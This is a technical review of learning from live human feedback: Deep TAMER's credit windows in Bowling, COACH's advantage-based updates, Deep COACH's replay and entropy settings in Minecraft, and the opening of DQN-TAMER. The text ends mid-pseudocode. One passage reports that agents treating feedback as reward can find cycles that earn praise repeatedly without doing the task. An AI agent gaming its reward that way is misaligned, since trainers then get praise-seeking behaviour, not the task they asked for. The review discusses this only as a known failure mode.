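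A trainer who waits to see how many pins fall presses the button seconds after the throw, and the gamma distribution gives almost no credit to actions that far back. The table shows how each distribution divides the credit for one signal, if the gamma distribution is cut off below 0.2 seconds, as Knox and Stone did with all their distributions:

| Time before the button press | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 seconds | Gamma(2.0, 0.28) |
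|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 second | 21% | 85% |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 26% | 15% |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 53% | under 1% |

Suppose the ball takes almost three seconds to reach the pins, and the trainer presses "good" exactly three seconds after the figure releases it. The release gets a credit of about 0.013 with the uniform distribution but only about 0.00005 with the gamma distribution, roughly 260 times less. With the gamma distribution, most of the praise goes to whatever the agent did in the last second, when the ball was nearly at the pins and the agent had little left to influence. The release barely changes the network. Replay does not help, because the agent replays each signal with the same credits.

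The delay between an action and the signal therefore has two parts: the time until the trainer can see how the action turned out, and the time she needs to react. Reaction times from psychology experiments can help estimate only the second part. The first part depends on the game, since a longer lane or a slower ball would need a longer window, and on the trainer. Someone who knows Bowling well may see that the figure is standing in the wrong place and press "bad" within half a second, while a beginner waits for the pins. For the quick trainer, the comparison in the table reverses in favor of the gamma distribution, which puts 85 percent of the credit in the last second, while the uniform distribution puts only 21 percent there.

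Even the same trainer probably does both. The trainers gave about one signal every 25 time steps, or about eight in a turn of 200 time steps, and a turn has at most two balls. They can't have saved all their signals for the falling pins. Some must have been about the walk to the release point or repeated an earlier judgment. One fixed distribution has to cover all of these. A wide one is safer than a narrow one in the wrong place, but it spreads credit over many irrelevant actions.

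The window from 0.2 to 4 seconds may not be the best one for Bowling either. A distribution that covered only delays of 2 to 4 seconds would give each credited step almost twice as much weight and leave out the last two seconds of the ball's roll. It might work better for feedback on the throw but worse for quick corrections to the figure's position.

Anyone who uses Deep TAMER on another task has to choose the window again. Knox and Stone used 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for Mountain Car, where the trainer can see at once which way the car is being pushed. They left tasks with delayed results to future work, and Bowling is a mild case of one. A practical way to set the window would be to record a few practice sessions and measure the time between throws and button presses. Warnell and colleagues could have used the 10-minute practice sessions in the Bowling experiment for this, but they did not record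 them.

### Why Bowling suits live human reward

To bowl well, the agent has to release the ball from the right place and then spin it in the right direction at the right moment. The trainer can judge a throw just by looking at the pins, without knowing which release point works. This is probably why some trainers' agents bowled better than the trainers did. Once an agent has learned a good throw, it can also repeat it exactly, which a person with a joystick or keyboard may not be able to do.

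Every turn also begins with the same ten pins, so a throw that works in the first turn should work in the others. The agent mostly needs to learn one good release point and one good spin, and its trainer gets many chances to correct the same few decisions.

The long credit window does less harm in Bowling than it would in many games, because for most of it the ball is rolling and the agent can do nothing but spin it once. In a game where the agent has to dodge something several times a second, the same window would cover dozens of moves that affect the outcome, and a single "good" would reinforce the mistakes among them too.

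Xiao and colleagues found other signs that Bowling is easy to teach through feedback. In their method, a person judges recorded games instead of live ones, and can slow them down or answer "not sure". The agent learns from both these judgements and the game's own points. They began with 500 judgements for Bowling but 5,000 for Skiing, another Atari game with late rewards, in which a skier has to pass through gates down a slope. In Bowling, judgements about actions alone worked almost as well as judgements about both actions and situations, while judgements about situations alone did not lead to high scores. This fits TAMER, which treats every signal as a label on an action.

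The experiment covers only Bowling, chosen because deep reinforcement learning did badly at it, and nine trainers are too few to measure how much results vary from person to person. *CREW* (2024) later had 50 people train agents on Bowling for five minutes each, using a modified version of Deep TAMER.

Deep TAMER would face a harder test in a game where good and bad moves look alike for a minute or more. A trainer could wait for the outcome, but at 20 time steps a second the agent would have taken more than a thousand further actions by then. She could instead judge each move by her own idea of good play, but then the agent could learn only what she already knows.

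## How does Deep COACH turn feedback into changes of behaviour?

Deep COACH does not predict what the trainer will say. Its network gives each action a probability, and a feedback signal directly raises or lowers the probabilities of the actions that came just before it. Arumugam and colleagues built it on COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which started from an experiment on how people score a dog. (D-COACH, from *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is a different method that learns from a trainer's corrections.)

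### The same step earns praise or blame

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without walking through green cells. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (reward), where zero meant "do nothing".

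The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two of three episodes, each participant saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, or a "good" dog that took the shortest route around them. In the last episode, every dog took the "alright" route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the scores for the first step of that episode, which was the same step from the same place in all three groups.

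That step scored +9.8 on average after bad behaviour, −18.3 after "alright" behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Only the bad-behaviour group differed reliably from the other two. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation above 20 in each group.

Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, but fatigue would have the same effect. Fatigue does not explain why one group praised the same step that another group criticised. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent because it depends on how the agent usually behaves as well as on the action.

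### The advantage of an action

COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes $a$ now and then follows its current policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of these returns, weighted by the probability of each action.

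Suppose the bad, "alright" and good routes are worth 0, 5 and 10 to the trainer. The advantage of the "alright" route then depends on the dog's habit:

| Dog's usual route | Value of that habit | Advantage of the "alright" route | Mean score in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | +5 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 5 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 10 | −5 | −10.8 |

The advantage also shrinks as the agent adopts an action. If the dog takes the bad route half the time and the "alright" one half the time, its habit is worth 2.5 and the "alright" route has an advantage of 2.5. Once it always takes the "alright" route, the advantage is zero. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers deliberately follow the same pattern. They praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement, reduce the praise as the animal adopts it, and punish it once the animal can do better.

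The middle row of the table does not fit, however. A dog that repeats its habit has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave it the lowest average score. They may have compared its route with the shortest one, which they knew the dog was supposed to learn, or lost patience because the dog had ignored their earlier scores. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but it doesn't show that people report the advantage.

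### From the advantage to an update

COACH adjusts the policy directly. The policy has weights $\theta$, and the policy gradient is the direction in which changing them raises the expected return $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\;Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the states the agent visits and the actions its policy picks there. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction of weight change that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Actions with high returns are therefore reinforced more strongly than actions with low returns.

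Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ leaves this average unchanged, because the subtracted part adds up to zero over the actions:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,V^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = V^\pi(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

So the advantage can take the place of the return, which makes the updates less noisy, as Poole and Lee explain. Many reinforcement-learning programs, called actor-critic algorithms, train a second model, the critic, to estimate how good the policy's actions are. In COACH the trainer is the critic. Her signal $f$ replaces the advantage, and the weights change by a step size $\alpha$ times the result:

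$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

In Deep COACH, any praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. In TAMER, by contrast, praise can weaken a behaviour. If a trainer presses "good" three times quickly and TAMER adds up the presses, it may predict a feedback of 3 for that action. A single "good" later then pulls the prediction down towards 1, possibly below that of another action. MacGlashan and colleagues saw this happen on a robot.

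If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the update leads to a policy that no small change can improve. A trainer cannot give exactly this feedback, because she sees which actions the agent takes but not the probability it gives each possible action. A button worth +1 or −1 also gives only the sign of the advantage, not its size. The original COACH adds up repeated presses, but Deep COACH records only +1, −1 or nothing at each time step.

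*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* shows that COACH can settle on the wrong policy when the trainer cares more about early rewards than late ones, because it has no discount factor $\gamma$. In one small example, the better choice changes when $\gamma$ passes 0.6, but COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1. The problem arises when the feedback is plain reward or marks each action as right or wrong, but COACH should still converge when the feedback is the advantage.

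MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated grid, where a program gave the feedback. Each algorithm did well with the kind of feedback it was designed for. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best, while TAMER failed to improve over all 100 episodes in 29 percent of its runs. This result may understate how well TAMER can do, because their paper's TAMER update adds each signal to a running total, whereas the 2009 algorithm moves its prediction towards the signal.

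### Storing windows of experience

A trainer who presses "good" may mean the last few actions rather than one. COACH handles this with an eligibility trace $e$, a running sum of policy gradients in which older ones fade:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The decay $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The original COACH updates its traces throughout the session and uses each signal once, when it arrives.

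Arumugam and colleagues wanted Deep COACH to reuse feedback signals, as DQN reuses its experience. Whenever the trainer gives a signal, Deep COACH stores the time steps since the previous signal as one window, keeping at most the last ten, and then starts an empty window. Each time step therefore belongs to at most one window, whereas Deep TAMER's credit windows overlap.

Deep COACH assumes that the trainer reacts one time step late, so it applies each signal to the previous action. Arumugam and colleagues put this delay at just over a second. A footnote in their paper gives four actions per second, which would make the delay a quarter of a second, but several hundred time steps in 10 to 15 minutes fits the longer figure.

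With their decay of $\lambda = 0.35$, a full window of ten steps divides the credit like this:

| Step in the window | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 65% |
| Second to last | 0.35 | 23% |
| Third to last | 0.1225 | 8% |
| The seven before that, together | 0.066 | 4% |

The last three steps carry about 96 percent of the weight, so cutting the window from ten steps to three would change little. Deep COACH relies on the trainer to react within a few seconds. If a Bowling trainer waited for the pins to fall before giving feedback, Deep COACH would need a longer window and a much larger $\lambda$.

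### The full algorithm

Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH starts with a pretrained, frozen encoder. It compresses an 84 by 84 colour image to 100 numbers, and a small network turns these into a score $z_a$ for each action. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Arumugam and colleagues describe the trainable part as two layers of at most 30 units each. If both are hidden layers, this part has up to 4,053 weights, including those for the three action outputs. That is about twice as many as in Deep TAMER's small network. Their trainers gave fewer than a hundred feedback signals per task.

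At every time step, the algorithm draws 16 stored windows at random, computes an eligibility trace for each, multiplies it by that window's signal, and averages the results. In pseudocode:

```
# before the live session
pretrain the encoder and freeze it, as in Deep TAMER

# live session
E = empty buffer of windows
w = empty window
for each time step t:
    observe state s[t]
    take the action a[t] with the highest probability
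    record p[t], the policy's probability for a[t]
    read the trainer's signal f (+1, -1, or 0 for silence)
    add s[t-1], a[t-1], p[t-1] to w

    if f is not 0:
        store the last 10 steps of w in E, together with f
        w = empty window

    if E is not empty:
        total = 0
        for each of 16 windows drawn at random from E:
            e = 0
            for each step (s, a, p) in the window, oldest first:
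                e = 0.35 * e + (pi(a|s) / p) * gradient of log pi(a|s)
            total = total + (the window's signal) * e
        g = total / 16 + 1.5 * gradient of the entropy of pi at s[t]
        move the weights a small step in direction g
```

In a run of 500 time steps, the algorithm draws 8,000 windows. With fewer than a hundred signals in the buffer, it uses each one more than 80 times on average.

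Deep COACH gives a new signal no priority. Deep TAMER updates its network as soon as a signal arrives, but Deep COACH only adds the new window to its buffer. If the buffer holds 50 windows, the new one has about a one-in-three chance of being in the next minibatch, where it counts for a sixteenth of the average. The trainer might wait several seconds before her latest press has any effect.

### Why the policy stays close to undecided

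A trainer who sees no effect from her feedback may get frustrated and give up. To make the agent respond quickly, Arumugam and colleagues kept its probabilities close together with entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for being undecided. The entropy of the policy in a state is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

The policy's entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action has probability 1. At every update, Deep COACH adds the gradient of the entropy in the current state, multiplied by $\beta = 1.5$.

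Suppose the agent can go forward, turn left or turn right, and the trainer presses "bad" whenever it goes forward. The gradient of the log probability of "forward" is $1 - \pi(\text{forward})$ for its own score and $-\pi(b)$ for the score of each other action $b$. Blame reverses these signs. If each signal changes the scores by 0.25 times the gradient, and left and right have equal scores, the number of signals needed to change the agent's top action is:

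| Lead of "forward" in score | Probability of "forward" | "Bad" signals until it loses the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 2 |
| 2 | 79% | 15 |
| 4.5 | 98% | about 130 |

A confident policy barely changes in response to feedback, because the gradient contains the factor $1 - \pi(\text{forward})$, which is only 0.02 when "forward" has a probability of 98 percent. Arumugam and colleagues reported that their version of the original COACH sometimes got "locked" into repeating a single action, and no amount of feedback could change it.

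The size of $\beta$ limits how confident the policy can become. Take the same three actions in a single state, and suppose every stored window contains one step, in which the trainer praised "forward" when all three actions were equally likely. The praise keeps raising the probability of "forward" and the entropy term keeps lowering it. They balance when

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{forward})}{\pi(\text{left})} = \frac{1}{\beta p}$$

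where $p = 1/3$ is the recorded probability. With $\beta = 1.5$ the right side is 2, so "forward" stops at about 79 percent, however often the algorithm replays the praise. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would be 30, and the policy would become practically certain.

If the agent drew its actions at random from a policy this undecided, it would behave erratically. With a 38 percent chance of going forward and 31 percent for each turn, it would turn most of the time even though going forward is the most likely action, and the trainer could hardly tell what she was judging. Deep COACH therefore always takes the most likely action. The trainer sees steady behaviour that a few signals can still change, although a few misleading signals can change it just as easily.

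### What the importance ratio corrects

The stored windows come from earlier versions of the policy, but the policy gradient is an average over the actions of the current one. The fraction $\pi(a|s)/p$ in the pseudocode, called the importance ratio, is meant to correct for this. It comes from Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, who worked out how to improve one policy with data from another. If a policy $\mu$ chose the actions, weighting each action by $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$ gives the average that $\pi$ would have produced for any quantity $x$:

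$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,x(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,x(a)$$

The importance ratio has a useful side effect when Deep COACH replays old negative feedback. *ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck, Littman and Papakipos, 2019) studied a driving program that learned from a fixed set of scored human steering decisions, and showed that a single example marked as bad can do lasting harm if the program keeps training on it. Suppose the best steering angle is 1, the program currently steers at −2, and its only example is an angle of −1 marked as bad. Each round of training pushes the program further from −1, and so further from 1. In Deep COACH, the ratio falls as the punished action becomes less likely, so the push fades.

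*Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, however, assumes that the agent picks its actions at random according to known probabilities. Deep COACH always takes the most likely action, so it takes that action with probability 1, whatever $p$ it records. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but argue that behaviour trainers cannot interpret would be a worse problem and that the update still captures the spirit of the correction. They also write that the original COACH always took the most likely action, although MacGlashan and colleagues' published pseudocode samples actions at random.

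The mismatch also changes which signals count most. Since the true probability of the chosen action was 1, the correct weight would be $\pi(a|s)$ alone. Dividing by $p$ multiplies it by up to 3, because the most likely of three actions has a probability of at least one third. The increase is largest for choices the agent made while undecided, which are mostly early ones. If the current policy gives an action a probability of 0.5, a signal for a choice made when that probability was 0.34 gets a weight of 1.47, and one for a choice made when it was 0.79 gets 0.63. The oldest feedback can therefore count more than twice as much as recent feedback on the same action.

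On the other hand, the limit of 3 avoids a common problem with importance ratios, which can become very large when an action was unlikely at the time and make learning unstable. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016) caps them for this reason. Deep COACH doesn't need a cap because it chooses greedily among three actions.

The ratio cannot make up for actions that the agent never tried. If the agent always goes forward at a certain spot, the buffer holds no feedback on turning left there, and the trainer can only teach it to turn by giving negative feedback for going forward until another action becomes more likely than going forward.

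### Old feedback on a changed agent

Even a correct importance ratio would fix only part of the problem. It adjusts for how likely the current policy is to take an action, but the trainer gave the stored feedback by judging that action against an older policy. If feedback depends on the policy, as the dog experiment showed, the trainer might now give the opposite signal for the same action.

The dog from the earlier example used to walk through the green cells, so the trainer praised it for taking the detour, which then had a probability of 0.4 under the policy. The dog has since learned the shortest route, and the detour's probability has fallen to 0.2. The trainer would now press "bad" for the detour, but the buffer still contains her "good". The importance ratio, 0.2/0.4, halves the weight of that praise. Because the ratio is always positive, it cannot turn the praise into blame, so each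 replay still makes the detour a little more likely.

Deep COACH's entropy regularisation makes this worse because it keeps every action fairly likely, so the old praise retains some of its weight. If the policy became nearly certain of the shortest route, the ratio for the detour would fall close to zero and the old praise would have almost no effect.

Old negative feedback is usually less of a problem than old praise. As the agent improves, an action that was worse than its old behaviour is normally worse than its new behaviour too. The exception is an action that was bad only because the agent couldn't handle what came next. For example, stepping onto a narrow ledge is a mistake until the agent learns to walk along it. In one of Arumugam and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, most of the trainers' early signals were negative, so the buffer may have contained little outdated praise.

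Later work supports the concern, though not conclusively. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined feedback from 50 people who each guided agents in three games for 5 to 10 minutes. They mapped short stretches of play by similarity and found that similar stretches often had very different scores. They concluded that people change their standards during training, for example by praising exploration early on and penalising it later. But the map does not show when each score was given, and a distracted or inconsistent trainer would produce the same pattern. The effect was also weaker in Bowling than in the other two games.

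Their solution was to compare scores only within ten consecutive samples, about 5 seconds of play, assuming that a person's standard stays roughly constant for that long. A Deep COACH buffer, by contrast, can mix signals given 10 minutes apart. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a similar weakness in a 2011 actor-critic algorithm that treated human feedback as ordinary reward. The algorithm learned useful policies from consistent feedback but worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent.

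The original COACH avoids the problem by using each signal once, to update the policy that the trainer has just watched. Deep COACH reuses signals to learn more from each one, even though the policy may have changed since the trainer gave them. This may be worthwhile with fewer than a hundred signals for a network of several thousand weights. Arumugam and colleagues did not test whether it is, since they reported no runs without replay and set no limit on the size of the buffer. They noticed that a few updates from the buffer could briefly make a trained agent misbehave. They attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, but outdated signals could have had the same effect.

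Keeping only the most recent 20 or 30 windows would be a simple way to limit outdated feedback, but it would also discard signals that are still valid. A simulation like the one MacGlashan and colleagues used could test whether that is worthwhile. In their grid, a program can compute the advantage of any action for any policy, so it could train one agent on the original signals and another on signals recalculated for the current policy before every replay. The difference in performance between the two agents would measure how much outdated feedback harms learning.

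## What did Deep COACH learn in Minecraft?

Two trainers taught Deep COACH agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the walls of a room, with fewer than a hundred feedback signals per task. Both trainers co-wrote the Deep COACH paper. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block but patrolled less well, and the original COACH did poorly on both tasks.

### A bare room in slow motion

Minecraft is a video game set in a three-dimensional world made of blocks. Arumugam and colleagues used Project Malmö, a platform for AI experiments in the game, to build a room of 10 by 10 squares with a gold block in the middle. The agent saw the room as colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, and each action continued until the agent picked the next one. Both tasks and all three methods used the same encoder, trained on 10,000 images from random play. The room probably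 suits such an encoder better than Bowling does, because the walls and the block are large and a random walk covers most of the possible views.

Arumugam and colleagues slowed Minecraft's clock from its normal 50 milliseconds per tick to 250, so that trainers had five times as long to react to each move. Training took 10 to 15 minutes, or only 2 to 3 minutes of ordinary game time.

The paper gives two inconsistent lengths for a time step, a quarter of a second and just over a second. A patrol run of 500 time steps would take about 2 minutes at the shorter length and more than 8 at the longer, and only the longer fits the reported training times. The agent may have needed several ticks to process an image and update its network. With five quarter-second ticks per action, a time step would last 1.25 seconds and a patrol run a little over 10 minutes.

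The discrepancy matters for Deep TAMER because it spread each feedback signal over the actions taken 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier. That window covers about seven time steps at four actions per second, but fewer than two if each step takes 1.25 seconds.

### Walking to the gold block

Each episode of the first task began with the agent at a random spot, facing the block, and lasted at most 200 steps. The computer kept a score that the agent never received: +200 for reaching the block and −1 for every time step. An agent that reached the block in 15 steps scored 185, and one that never reached it scored −200. The results cover five trials. The trainers did a warm-up run before each recorded run and left several hours between trials.

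Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reached the block consistently after a few episodes. The original COACH, a linear policy on the same encoder's output, finished some episodes but failed in others. The task may have been easy. If "facing" means that the block lay straight ahead, an agent that only moved forward would have solved it.

Arumugam and colleagues suspected that COACH locked into single actions because it maps many inputs directly to a few outputs. COACH's lack of entropy regularisation explains the locking at least as well. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot with a variant of COACH that changes the score of each action directly, which avoids this problem. Arumugam and colleagues do not mention this variant when describing their baseline, so they may have tested a weaker COACH than the one that worked on the robot.

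Deep TAMER needed many signals before its behaviour changed, and one likely reason is that it rarely learned from its buffer. Arumugam and colleagues updated it from the buffer every 10 time steps, the same interval Warnell and colleagues had used in Bowling. This allowed 1,800 buffer updates in a Bowling session but only 50 in a Minecraft run of 500 time steps. Deep TAMER also made one update for each new signal, while Deep COACH updated its network at every step.

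Sow and Taylor (2021) later reran this task and found little difference between Deep COACH and Deep TAMER. Their unreviewed manuscript, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced Policy-Dependant Human Feedback*, describes replacing the trainer with a program that compared the agent's distance from the block with its previous distance. Over ten trials, Deep COACH, Deep TAMER and Sow and Taylor's own variant of COACH all learned to reach the block consistently after a few episodes.

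### Patrolling the walls

In the second task, the trainers wanted the agent to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Arumugam and colleagues ran three trials of 500 time steps. At each step, they recorded the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around the centre, measured from its starting point. When the agent patrols properly, its distance stays roughly constant, and its angle changes steadily and jumps back after each lap, forming a sawtooth on a graph.

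At first, all the agents crossed the room or lingered in corners. Later they all kept a fairly steady distance from the centre, but their movements differed:

| Method | Reaching the block | Patrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Consistent after a few episodes | Regular clockwise laps, with brief lapses into the middle |
| Deep TAMER | Consistent after a few episodes | Slow laps with frequent stops; in some trials it forgot the task for good |
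| COACH, linear | Often failed | No regular movement |

The evidence that Deep TAMER stopped often is that its angle rose and fell more slowly than Deep COACH's. But the graph shows the average angle over three runs, which is hard to interpret. If three agents patrol perfectly but are a third of a lap apart, their average angle rises and falls three times per lap, by 120 degrees instead of 360. Separate graphs for each run would have shown how fast each agent walked.

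Deep TAMER also got stuck alternating between left and right turns, which Arumugam and colleagues attributed to overlapping credit windows. Suppose the agent turns left for one second, then right for one second. The trainer presses "bad" for the left turn 0.2 seconds after it ends, and "good" for the right turn when that turn ends. The window for "good" reaches back two seconds, so 56 percent of the praise goes to the left turn and 44 percent to the right. The left turn now has both praise and blame. If this keeps happening, the network predicts similar feedback for both turns, and a small change is enough to make the agent switch. Deep COACH avoids this because each time step belongs to at most one of its windows.

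### Forgetting and recovering

Towards the end of the patrol runs, the Deep COACH agents sometimes wandered into the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attributed this to a few unlucky updates from the buffer. In almost every case, the agent returned to its patrol after a few more updates. Entropy regularisation probably contributed to both the lapses and the recoveries, because it keeps the action probabilities so close together that a few updates can change which action the agent prefers.

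The trainers also gave more signals around that time to correct the lapses, so the paper does not show how many recoveries came from replaying old signals and how many from new ones.

In some Deep TAMER trials, the agent never recovered, perhaps because of overlapping windows. Deep TAMER's buffer had no size limit, so an action credited by mistake stayed in it, and the agent kept learning from the mistake. On MacGlashan and colleagues' robot, the original TAMER forgot behaviours when a single "good" pulled down a prediction that several quick presses had raised, but this is a less likely cause in Minecraft. If every signal there counted as +1 or −1, praise could only raise a prediction that was below 1.

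### Fewer than a hundred signals

Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 1,000 feedback signals per Bowling session, according to the January 2018 version of the Deep TAMER paper. That is more than ten times as many as Deep COACH needed in Minecraft.

A trainer who gave 90 signals over 500 time steps, however, judged about one step in six, while the Bowling trainers judged about one in 25. The Bowling agents also had 18,000 time steps to learn from, and their game had different demands. Comparing the two signal counts therefore does not establish which method learns more from each signal.

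In the gold-block task, most early signals were "bad", and the trainers then needed relatively few "good" ones to guide the agent. In both tasks, the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, and they had almost stopped by the end of the patrol runs. Arumugam and colleagues saw this decline as a sign that the feedback depended on the agent's current policy.

But a trainer with fixed standards who mostly punishes mistakes would also give less feedback as mistakes became rarer. The trainers' feedback to Deep TAMER declined too. The trainers were also authors of the paper and knew that Deep COACH does not count silence as criticism and keeps replaying earlier signals, so they had less reason to keep praising good behaviour. The experiment with the virtual dog is much better evidence for policy-dependent feedback.

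### Could an ordinary reward teach the patrol?

Arumugam and colleagues chose the patrol partly because they thought it was hard to express as a programmed reward. They argued that an agent that earned points at each corner and lost points for crossing the middle would only learn to stay in one corner and collect points there.

They are right about this reward, and about any reward that depends only on where the agent is. An agent that stays in the best square gets that square's reward at every step, while one that patrols gets the average reward of the squares it passes through, which can't be higher.

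A reward can also depend on how the agent moves, however. MacGlashan and colleagues use the standard definition, in which the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the state, the action and the next state. The room has 36 squares along its walls. If a programmer numbers them clockwise, with square 1 following square 36, this reward would work:

$$R(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the agent moves from square } k \text{ to square } k+1 \\ -1 & \text{if the agent moves from square } k+1 \text{ to square } k \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

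Patrolling earns the most reward per time step. If each move and each quarter turn takes one step, a full lap takes 36 moves and 4 turns and earns 36 points, or 0.9 per step. Circling repeatedly through the same corner earns 2 points for every 4 moves and 4 turns, or 0.25 per step, because the way back leads through the inside of the room. An agent that stays in a corner earns nothing, and one that paces back and forth earns nothing overall.

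Deep COACH's success also shows that an ordinary reward can express the patrolling task. Its policy picks each action from the current image alone, so a reward of 1 for every action the trained policy would take, and 0 for any other, would make patrolling optimal. This reward would be useless in practice, since writing it requires a trained agent.

The patrol requires memory if the reward should count only completed laps. The program then has to track which corners the agent has visited, which it can do by storing the last corner in the state.

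The weaker version of the claim holds up, since an obvious reward for patrolling fails and a good one takes some thought and access to the agent's position. Human feedback can fail too. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that agents that treat feedback as a reward to maximise often find cycles that earn praise repeatedly without doing the task. But a trainer can stop such a cycle by pressing "bad", whereas a programmed reward stays the same until someone rewrites it.

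### How fair was the comparison?

The patrol results come from three runs per method. With three runs, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with about 1.2 for five runs. Only large differences between methods would therefore be reliable.

The trainers also knew the algorithms and the kind of feedback each one is designed for. This could have helped them avoid some of the feedback that leads COACH to the wrong behaviour in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. Arumugam and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show what was possible, not that most users would succeed, and called for a study comparing the two deep methods when non-experts do the training.

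The Deep COACH researchers chose all the settings after what they describe as prolonged but informal tuning. Nothing in the paper suggests that they handicapped Deep TAMER on purpose, but people usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival one. For example, the long gaps between Deep TAMER's buffer updates suited Bowling but probably did not suit Minecraft.

Poole and Lee note that the tests covered few environments and included no comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also write that Deep TAMER performed all the behaviours at a subpar level, which is too harsh, because it reached the gold block as consistently as Deep COACH did.

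Arumugam and colleagues called their changes to COACH critical for success, but they never tested the changes by removing one at a time. The encoder alone was not enough, because their linear COACH used the same one and still did poorly. Linear COACH differed from Deep COACH in several ways, including the network, the replay buffer and the method for updating the weights. Removing the encoder, replay and entropy regularisation one at a time would give three versions to test. Three patrol runs per version, each with a warm-up, would make 18 sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, or at most four and a half hours of a trainer's time.

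A simulated trainer would make such tests even easier. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* used one to compare D-COACH with and without its replay buffer. In one comparison, the agent with a buffer learned more from corrections that were wrong 20 percent of the time than the agent without a buffer learned from perfect corrections. D-COACH's trainers indicate how to change an action instead of judging it, so the result does not directly apply to Deep COACH's buffer.

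Sow and Taylor also had ten people train agents on Bowling, where the ranking reversed: after 15 minutes, Deep TAMER scored higher than both Deep COACH and their own variant. They attributed this to the game's sparse and delayed reward, but the agents were learning from the trainers' signals, not from the score. A more likely explanation is that they kept the Minecraft settings, which limit each Deep COACH window to ten time steps. If the game ran at 20 time steps a second, as in the original Bowling experiment, ten steps cover half a second. Trainers in that experiment usually pressed the button 2 to 4 seconds after the throw, so a window ending at their praise would not have included the throw.

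## What does DQN-TAMER add, and has it learned from images?

DQN-TAMER trains an agent on a person's feedback and the task's programmed reward at the same time, so the agent can keep improving after the trainer leaves. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues introduced it in *DQN-TAMER* and tested it in small grid worlds without images. Another group later ran it on game screens, with feedback on replayed episodes.

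### A trainer who is late, distracted and soon gone

Arakawa and colleagues criticized earlier experiments for sometimes assuming that a trainer gives exact numerical scores, without delay, at every time step and for as long as the agent needs. Real trainers can usually say only whether an action was good or bad. Their feedback is delayed by an amount that varies with their concentration and with what is happening on the screen. They also miss many actions, and they may leave before the agent has finished learning.

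Deep TAMER already handles yes-or-no signals, delays and missed actions, but once the trainer leaves, its agent can only replay the old signals. DQN-TAMER needs a programmed reward to keep learning after that, so it suits tasks that already have a usable score. For a task like the Minecraft patrol, someone would first have to write a reward function.

### Two networks and one choice

The agent has two networks. One learns Q-values $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ from the programmed reward, exactly as a DQN does. The other learns the predicted-feedback function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ from the trainer's signals, as in Deep TAMER. The networks share nothing during training and meet only when the agent picks an action:

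$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\alpha_q \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a)\big]$$

The weights $\alpha_q$ and $\alpha_h$ set how much each network counts. Both start at 1, and $\alpha_h$ shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every time step. With $\alpha_h = 0$ the agent is an ordinary DQN, and with $\alpha_q = 0$ it is Deep TAMER. In pseudocode:

```
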